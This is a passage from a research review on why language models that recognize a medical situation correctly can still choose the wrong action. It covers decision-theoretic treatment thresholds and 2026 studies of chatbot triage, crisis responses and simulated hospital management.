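# The gap between recognizing a situation and choosing the right action in language models

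## What recognition and action each require

People ask language models what is happening in a situation, such as a set of symptoms, a dispute over a lease, or a strange entry in a server log, and what to do about it. Recognition is correctly identifying the situation. Action choice is selecting the next step, whether the model recommends that step or takes it itself. Models often do better at recognition than at action choice, but researchers still disagree about how much better, and how much of the difference comes from the way the tests are scored.

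A doctor can recognize a patient's condition and still choose the wrong treatment. In *Phenotypes of Management Reasoning Struggle in Postgraduate Medical Education* (Parsons, Kelleher and colleagues, 2026), a supervisor describes one such case. Her or his trainee judged that a patient was hypovolemic, meaning that too little fluid was circulating in the body, but planned to continue diuresis, which makes the body shed fluid. If the diagnosis was right, the plan would have made the patient worse.

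### From a probability to a decision

A diagnosis assigns a label to a case. To act, a doctor also needs to know which options are available, what each would lead to if the diagnosis is right and if it is wrong, and how bad each kind of error would be. Acting also requires committing to one option. A doctor can leave a diagnosis at "probably not a heart attack," but the patient with chest pain either goes to the hospital or stays home.

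Decision theory has a standard rule for such choices: take the option with the lowest expected cost. To find an option's expected cost, multiply the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. In the simplest case there are two options, acting and holding back, and one uncertain fact, whether the emergency is real. Call its probability p. Acting costs something only if there is no emergency, and holding back only if there is one:

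Expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × C(needless action)

Expected cost of holding back = p × C(missed case)

Acting is the better choice when its expected cost is the smaller of the two. Add p × C(needless action) to both sides of that inequality, divide by the sum of the two costs, and the rule becomes a threshold on p. Act when

p > C(needless action) / [C(needless action) + C(missed case)]

Suppose a caller's symptoms indicate a 10 percent chance of an emergency, and missing an emergency is 50 times as harmful as a needless trip to the emergency department.

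| | Emergency (p = 0.10) | No emergency (0.90) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the hospital | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Stay home | 50 | 0 | 5 |

The caller's 10 percent chance of an emergency is well above the threshold for going, which is 1/51, or just under 2 percent. "Probably not an emergency" is therefore the right classification, but "stay home" is the wrong action, because its expected loss is more than five times that of going. A model could give both answers without being wrong about any medical fact, and it would get full marks on a test that only measured classification.

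Doctors call this rule the treatment threshold, and it comes from the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out the original version, which uses benefits and harms in place of costs. B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it. H is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it. The threshold is then 1/(1 + B/H), and with B = 50 and H = 1 it is again 1/51. This version makes it clearer that the cost of a missed case is only the harm that treatment would have prevented. If treatment does nothing for the disease, B is zero, the threshold rises to 1, and even a certain diagnosis gives no reason to treat.

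Often it is also possible to find out more before acting. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds in the probability of disease for a doctor who has a test available. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one. The test is worth doing only between them, where its result could change the decision. The width of that range depends on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment.

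The classic formula assumes that the probability of disease and the value of each outcome are independent. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that this fails when the event that treatment should prevent also defines the disease. Their main example is recurrent blood clots, where the clot would count in both the probability and the harm. They propose taking the underlying condition as certain and treating when the risk of a new clot exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of clots it prevents. If a blood thinner seriously harmed 2 patients in 100 and prevented 80 percent of clots, and a patient minded both events equally, the threshold would be a 2.5 percent risk. They also note that doctors' actual thresholds tend to lie far from the calculated ones, so the model works better as a standard for decisions than as a description of them.

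Medical facts alone don't determine how bad each kind of error is. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral, referral is the better choice whenever the probability of an emergency is above 1 in 11. If a needless referral is ten times as bad as a missed emergency, the threshold is 10 in 11. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that no single ratio is correct for everyone, since different ratios may be reasonable for a crowded city hospital, a remote clinic and an anxious parent at midnight. Two advisers can therefore agree on the probability and disagree on the action without either having made a medical mistake. Anyone who writes a test with one correct action per case has therefore also chosen a ratio, knowingly or not.

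### Predicting what will happen and predicting what an action will do

B and H are harder to estimate than the arithmetic suggests, because each compares what would happen to the same patient under two courses of action, only one of which will ever take place. Diagnosis requires no such comparison. The doctor infers what is probably the case from what they observe, and the pattern can be learned from a good record of past patients.

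*Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) applies to medicine the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for the difference between predicting an outcome and predicting the effect of an action. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among patients with characteristics x. P(y | do(t), x) is the probability of y if someone gives such patients treatment t, regardless of what their doctors would have chosen. Weisenthal's running example is statins, which lower cholesterol. Guidelines recommend a statin when a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke exceeds a cutoff such as 10 percent. That risk is an estimate of P(y | x) from a calculator built on observational records. It leaves out how much the statin would lower this patient's risk and how the patient weighs muscle pain from the drug against a stroke.

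An invented example shows how far the two probabilities can diverge. Of 200 patients, 100 have a severe form of a disease and 100 have a mild form. A drug cuts the death rate from 40 to 30 percent in severe cases and from 10 to 5 percent in mild ones. Doctors favor the sickest patients, so they give the drug to 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. Of the 100 patients who get the drug, 25 die, compared with 16 of the 100 who don't. A model that had learned the pattern in these records would correctly predict that treated patients die more often. But it would be wrong to advise against the drug, because 35 patients would die if everyone were treated and 50 would die if nobody were.

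Comparing patients within each level of severity, and then averaging, removes the error, but only if the records include severity. If doctors acted on something they never wrote down, no one can detect the error from the data alone, as Weisenthal stresses. Randomized trials avoid the problem by assigning treatment at random. In *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2026) review 119 studies of clinical prediction and warn that models trained on care records can confuse the course of a disease with the habits of the clinicians treating it.

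Besides patient records, language models' training text includes trial reports, guidelines and textbook accounts of how drugs work, which is also how most doctors learn the effects of treatments. Weisenthal is concerned about models that imitate what clinicians usually do. Such a model will choose well where clinicians followed good evidence and badly where the profession does not know how to treat the disease. The goal of imitation does not take into account how the patient fares.

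### Diagnostic and management reasoning

Medical educators arrived at a similar distinction through teaching. They call the part that comes after diagnosis management reasoning, which covers decisions about treatment, further tests, follow-up visits and the use of scarce resources. *Management reasoning* (Cook, Sherbino and Durning, 2018), a short commentary, lists five ways in which it differs from diagnostic reasoning. *Management Reasoning* (Cook, Durning and colleagues, 2019), a longer article, develops the contrast. Diagnosis is mainly classification. One can usually call a diagnosis correct or incorrect, and settle it at a single point in time given enough information. Management is the negotiation of a plan that the doctor then monitors and adjusts, and there are typically several reasonable plans. Preferences matter in management but should not affect diagnosis. For example, a patient's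 dread of needles may well affect what to prescribe for her diabetes, but has no bearing on whether she has it.

The contrast is conceptual, and the 2019 article lists as an open question whether the underlying thought processes differ. *Management reasoning scripts* (Cook, Stephenson and colleagues, 2022) proposes that doctors store ready-made sequences of options and tasks, separate from their knowledge of how illnesses develop. Its evidence is ten short videos of staged consultations.

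Parsons and colleagues interviewed 20 leaders of American training programs about 15 trainees who had needed remedial help with management. Some trainees could list the possible diagnoses but had no plan to offer. Others could produce a plan when given the diagnosis but stalled when they had to get from diagnosis to plan themselves, which suggests that they had the knowledge but did not apply it. The study shows that people can have the necessary knowledge and still fail to connect it, but not how common this is, because the interviewers asked specifically for trainees with management trouble.

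Plans are harder to test than diagnoses because several plans can be reasonable in the same situation. Scoring a language model against a single reference answer, the one counted as correct, is usually fair for a diagnosis. With plans, it can count sensible choices as errors, so some of the measured gap between recognition and action may come from the scoring.

### Task-level, case-level and internal gaps

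Researchers have used the word "gap" for findings that differ in kind.

A task-level gap is a difference between average scores on separate recognition and action tasks. A clear example comes from *ClinEnv* (2026), a simulated hospital in which models work through patients' electronic records in stages. It scores models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding the items on a reference list and not adding wrong ones. Models averaged 0.40 on stages that required only diagnoses and 0.13 on stages that required management decisions, and every model scored lower on management. A reader cannot tell from these averages whether a model that chose the wrong drug for a patient had diagnosed that patient correctly.

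A case-level gap is a wrong action on a case the model recognized correctly. To find one, researchers have to collect both answers on the same case. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) come close in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*. They gave six small models 200 cases with the cost of each error stated, and asked for a probability and an action in the same response. One case is a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. Needless academic support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is the right choice at any dropout risk above 9.1 percent. If a model puts the risk at 60 percent and withholds support, its action contradicts its own estimate. When asked for a direct answer, each model made this kind of error in between a quarter and a half of its decisions.

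Strictly speaking, that is incoherence. It is a case-level gap only where the stated probability was also sound, which the experiment did not test. It is also not a fixed trait of language models, since contradictions fell to between 5 and 8 percent in three of the six models when they were told to reason step by step. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested a range of models on 500 cases in each of three fields (kidney-disease screening, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments), with 16 differently worded questions per case. The most capable models acted much as if they held one probability per case and applied a threshold to it. Weaker models' thresholds changed with the wording, and these models often required a higher probability before acting when the action was presented as a bet. All these were single decisions, mostly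 with the costs or the threshold stated. An agent, meaning a model that acts in steps and reads the result of each action before choosing the next, seldom has a problem specified so clearly.

An internal gap exists when researchers can read information from a model's internal activity that does not show in its output. They usually read it with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, probed four open models from 2024 as the models rated 768 patients' risk of diabetes. The probes separated patients who developed the disease from those who did not about as well as conventional statistical methods do. Other probes could detect whether the prompt gave more weight to missed cases or to false alarms. The models' answers failed to combine the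 two kinds of information. More weight on missed cases should push a model toward "high risk", and more weight on false alarms should push it away from that answer. Only 2 of 12 pairings of model and wording passed both of the study's tests for this. Most of the responses to a larger weight shifted in the same direction, whichever error the weight applied to.

Evidence for one of these gaps is not evidence for another. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 diagnoses right and, for the same patients, 70 of 100 actions right. The task-level gap is zero, but anywhere from 0 to 30 patients may have received a right diagnosis and a wrong action. With 80 right diagnoses and 60 right actions, the number is between 20 and 40. If the two tasks use different patients, as separate benchmarks usually do, the averages do not set these bounds. Researchers train probes on the correct labels, so a probe may pick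 up information that the network never uses to form an answer. A successful probe for diabetes therefore does not show that the model would have named diabetes if asked. A model that names the disease in its answer and then picks the wrong drug has a case-level gap whether or not anyone has probed it.

The names used in the literature do not match these distinctions very well. "Knowing-doing gap" is the usual phrase for a case-level gap in agents, and "know-act gap", "belief-action gap" and "knowledge-to-action gap" are close variants. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses a very similar name for an internal gap, in which probes detect errors that the model's stated confidence does not reflect.

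## Health chatbots asked about emergencies

People who describe symptoms to a chatbot often want to know how soon they need care. Triage means choosing an urgency level, so it is a choice of action. Undertriage means recommending less urgent care than the case requires, and overtriage means recommending more.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

On January 7, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions from the public. Within four days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York had tested it with 960 prompts. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

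The team wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine. Each case had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as vital signs and lab results. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's sex, whether there was a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, and whether there was an obstacle to getting care, such as limited insurance. The model had to give a short explanation, a confidence rating and one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now.

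Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the reference answers. They accepted one level as correct for half of the vignettes and two adjacent levels for the other half. On the vignettes with one correct level, ChatGPT Health did worst at the two ends of the scale.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| B (within weeks) | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
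| C (24–48 hours) | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D (emergency) | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

The chatbot undertriaged 33 of the 64 emergency responses, always to level C. It overtriaged 83 of the 128 responses about patients who could stay home, though it sent none of these patients to the emergency department.

The four emergency vignettes covered only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 misses came from one of them, an asthma attack. The patient was a 36-year-old who had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. In the version with test results, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly high. That is a danger sign, because people in an asthma attack usually breathe fast enough to push the level down, and a rise suggests that they are tiring. ChatGPT Health called it "an early sign you're not ventilating well," but recommended a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours on the grounds that the findings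 did not prove respiratory failure and the patient was "still speaking in full sentences."

The other five misses involved diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. ChatGPT Health named the condition, described it as early or mild, and advised waiting a day or two. DKA is by definition an emergency, so these are clear case-level gaps between recognition and action. All five misses came from the version of the case that included lab results. When given only the symptoms, ChatGPT Health sent the same patient to the emergency department all 16 times. Four of the five misses were on variants with a Black patient, but the effect of race was not statistically significant across the whole test.

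The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health did not undertriage any of them in 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the model identifies classic emergencies but fails when urgency depends on how an illness is progressing. This explanation fits the asthma responses well, but two conditions are too few to establish it.

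Where two urgency levels were acceptable, only 3 of 480 answers fell below the lower one, though the model usually picked the less urgent level when the choice was between C and D. In these borderline cases, the misleading remark raised the share of answers that changed level from 3.3 to 13.3 percent, and most of the changed answers stayed within the acceptable range.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the study did not represent how people use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). Digital Health Insights reported a more specific objection from the company, that ChatGPT is meant for conversations in which users add details when asked follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because users leave out symptoms that the vignettes spelled out.

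### The same cases in other formats

The prompts instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the result came from such instructions. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

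Their first study used 17 new cases, which language models wrote under a physician's direction. In one experiment, five models answered the same asthma case 25 times when they had to choose a letter and 25 times in free text. When they had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. In free text, all three recommended it every time. The other two models, both Claude models, recommended it every time in both formats.

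In the first version of the paper, which contained only this study, the team blamed the evaluation format rather than the models' capability. The team then ran a second study on the basic variant of each of the original 60 vignettes, and the direction of the effect reversed. Six models answered each case in four formats. For two of the formats, a language model rewrote the case as a patient might put it, keeping every fact. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency.

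| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Undertriage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Free text eliminated undertriage on the new asthma case, but on the original emergencies, combining it with the patient's style of writing raised the undertriage rate from 17 to 50 percent.

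Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, as judges to convert free-text answers into letters on the four-point scale. The judges were instructed to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed. In the DKA case without lab results, the tested models typically told the patient that this looked like DKA and that they should check their glucose and ketones right away and see someone that day. They added that the patient should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24–48 hours," so the judges often recorded "see someone today" as C, and the answer counted as undertriage. But a patient who followed the advice and got a high reading would go straight to the emergency department.

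On the four emergencies, every free-text answer that a judge placed below D was rated C. By the team's keyword count, about 60 percent of free-text answers across all 60 vignettes recommended more urgent care only if something the model did not yet know turned out to be true. In decision-theoretic terms, these answers recommend a test before the final choice, which is not one of the four lettered options. When the models had to answer the same message about DKA with a single letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

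The experiment shows that the measured rate depends heavily on the format, but it does not prove that the advice was equally good in every format. The models wrote a new answer each time, so they may actually have recommended less urgent care in free text than by letter. Judges assessed only the free-text answers, and they disagreed with each other on 11.5 percent of them. The letter-only format also prohibited any explanation, while the original format required one. Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that a companion study of small open models places the effect at the point where the network selects a letter, rather than where it processes the case.

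The reference answers are uncertain too. A physician reviewed 24 of the free-text answers, a sample weighted toward hard cases. For 15 disputed answers, the physician's own choice of urgency level fell within the benchmark's acceptable range only 6 times. The sample also included two answers about the symptom-only emergencies, which produced most of the undertriage. The physician thought level C described both answers accurately and was appropriate advice. This was one physician's opinion of a small sample.

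In a further trial, the team instructed the models to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon a doctor must see the patient, then choose one of four levels of care. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90 percent, up from 74 percent when it answered the same messages in free text without the instruction. But Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 81 to 67 percent. Each model ran only once per case, and the levels differed from the original ones, so the trial mainly confirms that wording affects scores.

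### What survives of the original finding

Ramaswamy and colleagues' count is a valid record of how one product answered one kind of prompt in January 2026, but a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. Under the original format, six other models undertriaged in 8 of 48 emergency responses, all on the symptom-only asthma case. ChatGPT Health undertriaged only one of the four basic variants.

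All six models sent the DKA patient with lab results to the emergency department in every run and every format. The case-level gap in ChatGPT Health's answers, which named DKA but advised waiting, therefore does not seem typical of stronger models. ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model. But in every format, most answers gave the symptom-only asthma patient a level below D. This is a failure only if someone who can speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses must go to the emergency department immediately, and the physicians in the two studies disagreed about that.

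Misleading remarks may also affect systems other than ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 on all 16 original variants of the symptom-only DKA case. It recommended emergency care in all 8 variants without the misleading remark but in only 1 of the 8 with it. GPT-5.2 did so in all 16.

Neither study scored recognition separately from triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 benchmark of respiratory questions, scored both on 50 high-risk responses per model. ChatGPT-5.5 recognized all the warning signs in 44 responses and recommended an acceptable level of urgency in 42. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 39 and 36, and Grok 4.1 scored 34 and 31. Triage scores were only four to six percentage points below recognition scores, and the models ranked in the same order on both. However, the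 totals don't show how often a model recognized all the warning signs but recommended an unacceptable level of urgency in the same response. ChatGPT-5.5 could have done this in as few as 2 responses or as many as 8.

### Errors toward too much care

Other tests of chatbots have found mostly overtriage, or advising more urgent care than a case needs, although undertriage of emergencies gets the most attention. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes, using a similar four-level scale with "within a week" as the second level. The chatbots undertriaged emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5 percent). Of their 786 errors at all levels, 763 were overtriage. They were right on only about a fifth of the cases that needed an assessment within a week.

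The 23 missed emergencies resemble the asthma responses. The chatbots often recognized that patients were deteriorating severely or could no longer protect themselves. They then justified waiting 24 to 48 hours by noting that a standard sign of an emergency, such as active suicidal intent or current violence, was absent. They reported high confidence in all 23 cases.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that the chatbots' errors were better explained by misplaced boundaries between urgency levels than by an inability to tell which patients were worse off. The chatbots ordered the cases by urgency in similar ways and differed mainly in where they drew the boundaries. The researchers then fitted a simple relabeling rule to each chatbot. For example, if a chatbot usually answers "within 48 hours" for patients who can wait a week, the rule would change that answer to "within a week." The rules improved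 accuracy on newly worded messages about the same cases without causing more missed emergencies, but the researchers did not test them on new cases.

The chatbots judged relative severity fairly well, and much of their error came from turning that judgment into a recommendation, which is a simple form of the gap between recognition and action. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies also tended to overtriage more, as one would expect if they differed mainly in their thresholds for recommending urgent care. A recommendation that is more urgent than the reference answer may therefore reflect a different view of how bad each kind of error is, rather than a misreading of the patient. Clinicians also agreed less with one another on the intermediate levels of urgency, where the chatbots were least accurate.

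Free text did not cause more undertriage here. When the researchers removed the four levels from the prompt and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the chatbots still recommended immediate care for 96 percent of the emergencies. This may be because a psychiatric emergency rarely involves a home test to do first, so the models had less reason to give the conditional advice that the judges had marked down in the DKA case. The request for a single sentence may also have discouraged such advice.

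*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with ten physicians. The cases came from a patient forum, cancer patients' messages and medical exam questions, among other sources. For each case, the physicians and models answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether to order a test, referral or other resource. The majority vote of three physicians set the reference answer. The researchers distinguished harm, which includes withholding care a patient needs, from overburden, which is recommending care a patient does not need.

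Most of the models overburdened more than the physicians did, even though several were about as accurate overall. GPT-4o was right on 91.7 percent of decisions, compared with 90.5 percent for the physicians. Overall accuracy can hide a bias toward one answer, because one answer was much more common and always giving the more common answer would have scored about 84 to 86 percent. Llama 3.3, for instance, was right on 89.5 percent of decisions about visits, but the average of its accuracy for patients who needed a visit and its accuracy for patients who did not was only 69 percent.

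Small changes in wording also shifted the models' advice. One patient wrote about stomach pain after a spicy lunch. The physicians thought no test was necessary, and all five models agreed. In a second version, the patient sounded less sure, using phrases such as "might have" and "possibly spicy." The physicians' answer stayed the same, but all five models recommended a test or other resource. Hedging could also lead models to recommend less care. A cancer patient reported a week of painful, difficult swallowing, and after a slight rewording, four of the five models no longer recommended a visit.

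Gourabathina and colleagues looked only at cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same, to check that the rewrites had not changed the medical facts. The models' accuracy still fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, while the physicians' rose by just under one. All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. The tendency toward too much care also appears in the newer models that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested.

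Neither study asked the models for a diagnosis, so neither can show how often a model recommended too much care after correctly identifying the patient's condition.

### Recognizing a suicidal crisis and offering help

A person who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts needs more from the reply than the right level of urgency. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's messages. A model drafted a checklist for each conversation, and the clinicians and counselors reworded most of the items and added many of their own. The checklists cover, among other things, whether a reply identifies the distress, calms the situation and points to suitable resources. Each model went through the conversations three times, and a panel of three language models graded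 its final replies.

The researchers counted a crisis as recognized if the reply met every identification item on the checklist. That happened in 36,337 conversations, or about two thirds of those with both identification and resources items. In 35.3 percent of the recognized conversations, the reply failed at least one resources item, such as naming a particular crisis service or safety step. This failure rate was 15.9 percent for the strongest model and 69.6 percent for the weakest. The weakest model recognized 322 crises, compared with 1,786 for the strongest. On a smaller set marked by clinicians, the overall failure rate was 38 percent, nearly the same as the panel's figure for that set.

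This measure counts a whole case as a failure if the model misses even one item. If a checklist had two resources items and a model had an 80 percent chance of meeting each, independently of the other, it would miss at least one 36 percent of the time. A model could therefore be fairly good at offering help and still produce a rate like the one in the study.

Rein and colleagues examined a random sample of 200 failed conversations to see what was missing. A language model coded them first, citing a quote for every offer of help, and one of the researchers independently coded 20 as a check. In 94.5 percent of the conversations, the model being tested had encouraged the user to contact human help, such as a crisis line, a professional or a trusted person. In 77 percent, it had named a crisis line or emergency service. In 8 percent, it had made no suggestion adequate to the risk.

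Some of the failures also came from counting only the final reply. In 21 percent of the conversations with several turns, the model had suggested human help earlier but not in its final reply. For most users in the sample, the problem was therefore incomplete or generic guidance. Telling someone with a specific plan to "reach out to a professional" is worse than helping them contact a crisis line, but it is different from recognizing the danger and offering nothing.

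The researchers also tested whether the models could tell what their replies lacked. They showed 22 models one of their own failed replies next to a clinician's reply that met the missed item, and asked which message was better. Separately, they told the models what the item was and asked which reply met it. They weighted the missed items by their importance on the checklists. For items carrying 85 percent of the total weight, the models could identify the reply that met the item but did not consider it the better message. For items carrying 4 percent, they could not identify which reply met the item.

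When the missed item concerned resources, the models explicitly defended the omission in 39 percent of their explanations, which suggests that much of the measured gap is a disagreement about what a good reply contains. A model that considers a list of hotlines unhelpful in a particular conversation has made a different choice from the clinicians, though not necessarily a worse one. Style also affected the models' preferences. They preferred the reply that met the item 34 percent of the time when another model had written it, compared with 10 percent otherwise. A model's preference between finished replies also does not explain why it wrote what it did.

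The size of the gap can depend on which action a study measures. *Large language models for late-life depression*, from September 2026, found that ChatGPT recognized all the warning signs in 48 of 60 responses (80 percent), chose an acceptable level of urgency in 72 of 90 (80 percent), and gave a complete crisis response in 12 of 30 (40 percent). The recognition rate was therefore the same as the rate for urgency but 40 percentage points higher than the rate for complete crisis responses. The three figures cover different sets of responses, so they do not measure how often ChatGPT recognized the warning signs in a case but failed to act correctly.

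Part of a chatbot's response to a crisis can also come from safeguards that operate separately from its written answer. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to the American 988 crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with the case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. All 32 responses advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the study considered acceptable. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to the version with only symptoms but in none of the 16 responses to the version that added normal lab results, even though such results do not make suicidal thoughts less dangerous. Since the recommended urgency never changed, the inconsistency probably came from whatever triggers the banner rather than from the model's assessment of the patient.

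Rein and colleagues found a similar problem in a filter that sometimes left Claude Fable 5's final reply empty. This happened in 7.5 percent of the model's attempts overall, but the rate was 34 percent in conversations with escalating agitation and under 1 percent in those about planning a suicide. The filter responded more to agitation than to danger, and a user who got an empty reply did not benefit from anything the model had recognized. The researchers could not tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model.

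### Recommending treatments that the model rates poorly

One way to avoid disputes over reference answers is to compare a model's advice with its own judgment. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, did this for mental health treatments. They wrote 19 cases in three styles, as told by a clinician, a family member or the patient. For these cases, they asked 41 models one open question about what to recommend and four about whether to recommend any medications, therapies, procedures or apps. In a separate task, 29 of the models rated long lists of treatments for the same cases, from −3 for clearly wrong or harmful to +3 for an excellent choice.

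The two sets of answers mostly agreed. Depending on the model, 3 to 14 percent of recommendations were treatments that the same model had rated below zero for the same case. For the open question, the range was only 0 to 7 percent. The models named poorly rated treatments mostly when asked about a particular type of treatment. For example, they gave deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, an average rating of −1.8 as a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Yet they recommended it in 95 percent of responses when asked about procedures, compared with 13 percent of responses to the open question.

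Most of these apparent contradictions come from conditional advice, as in the DKA answers. In the rating task, models judged how suitable each treatment was as an initial choice, while their recommendations could include later options. Of the 408 responses that mentioned deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, 382 reserved it for patients who had not responded to other treatment. Nearly all the responses that mentioned benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, for anxiety included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that the drugs were not the first choice. A model can rate a drug as a bad first treatment and recommend it as a possible later one without contradicting itself. Flathers and colleagues counted conditional suggestions as recommendations because readers may notice a treatment's name and miss the conditions.

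The audit found a larger difference between clinicians and patients in what the models recommended unprompted. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that American regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked about medication, the models recommended it in 91 percent of responses to clinicians and 79 percent of responses to patients. When asked the open question, they did so in 92 percent of responses to clinicians but only 18 percent of responses to patients. The models evidently connected the drug with the condition in both situations, since they named it to most patients who asked about medication. The researchers deliberately set no correct answers, so the audit doesn't establish whether the models should have raised the drug unprompted with patients.

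## Treatment choices in hospital and cancer care

Hospital doctors choose from hundreds of drugs and procedures, often several times during one patient's stay, whereas a chatbot that advises the public only has to pick a level of urgency from a short list. *ClinEnv* tests models on these hospital decisions in a simulated hospital, where they scored about three times as high on diagnosis as on management.

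### A hospital stay in stages

The developers started with the electronic records of 3,509 real admissions to one American academic hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the discharge notes, listed the decisions the doctors had made and located each one in the record. The developers' software then cut each record into stages that end just before a decision, and added a last stage for the discharge diagnoses. This produced 9,297 stages with 26,043 decisions for a model to reproduce.

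The model under test begins with no information about the patient. It can question the patient, a nurse, the laboratory and the file of earlier admissions. GPT-5.4-mini plays all four sources and answers only from the part of the record each would have. The model asks one question at a time, for up to 60 turns per stage, and then submits its final choice of drugs, procedures or diagnoses. The interface shows how many of each to submit. Before the next stage, the model is told what the doctors actually did, so its mistakes do not carry over.

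One patient was a woman with chest pain, fatigue and anemia. Her doctors examined her upper gut with a camera, started iron tablets, and later prescribed tramadol for rib pain. GPT-5.4 asked about her symptoms, ordered a blood count, requested iron studies that the hospital had never run, and correctly chose the camera examination. At the next stage it also chose iron tablets, but with a different iron salt from the one her doctors used.

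GPT-5.4 was the strongest of the seven models. The others were its two smaller versions and open models from 2024 and early 2025.

| GPT-5.4's score (0 to 1) | All admissions | Admissions with three or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Procedures | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Drugs | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| All stages together | 0.31 | 0.24 |

GPT-5.4 averaged 0.17 on stages that required a drug or a procedure. Three quarters of these decisions concern drugs, so this average mostly reflects the low drug score.

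The overall score is lower in long admissions partly because each admission has only one diagnosis stage, so long admissions contain a larger share of the harder management stages. By a rough calculation, this accounts for more than half of the drop. But management scores also fell within admissions. GPT-5.4 scored 0.21 at the first management stage and less than 0.03 by the fourth, while its questions rose from about four per stage to more than fifty. Most of the extra questions produced no new information. The model was always told the doctors' real decisions, so its own earlier errors did not carry over into later stages. However, patients who reach a fourth management stage are probably more complicated cases, so the length of the record may not be the only cause of the decline.

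The developers also measured coverage, the share of key facts in the available record that a model's questions brought out. Higher coverage barely correlated with better decisions (0.08 across all stages and 0.04 for GPT-5.4). They conclude that clinical judgment limits the models more than access to information does.

The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion, because coverage counts every key fact, whether or not it matters for the decision. GPT-5.4 obtained 89 percent of the nurse's facts but only 25 percent of the laboratory's, so it could have had decent coverage and still missed the one blood result that should have determined the drug. Harder cases may also prompt more questions, which would hide any benefit of asking. *ClinEnv* has a direct mode that shows the model the whole record at once, and comparing the two modes stage by stage would be a better test.

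### How much credit a near miss earns

The gap between 0.51 and 0.10 looks enormous, but the two scores come from different scales.

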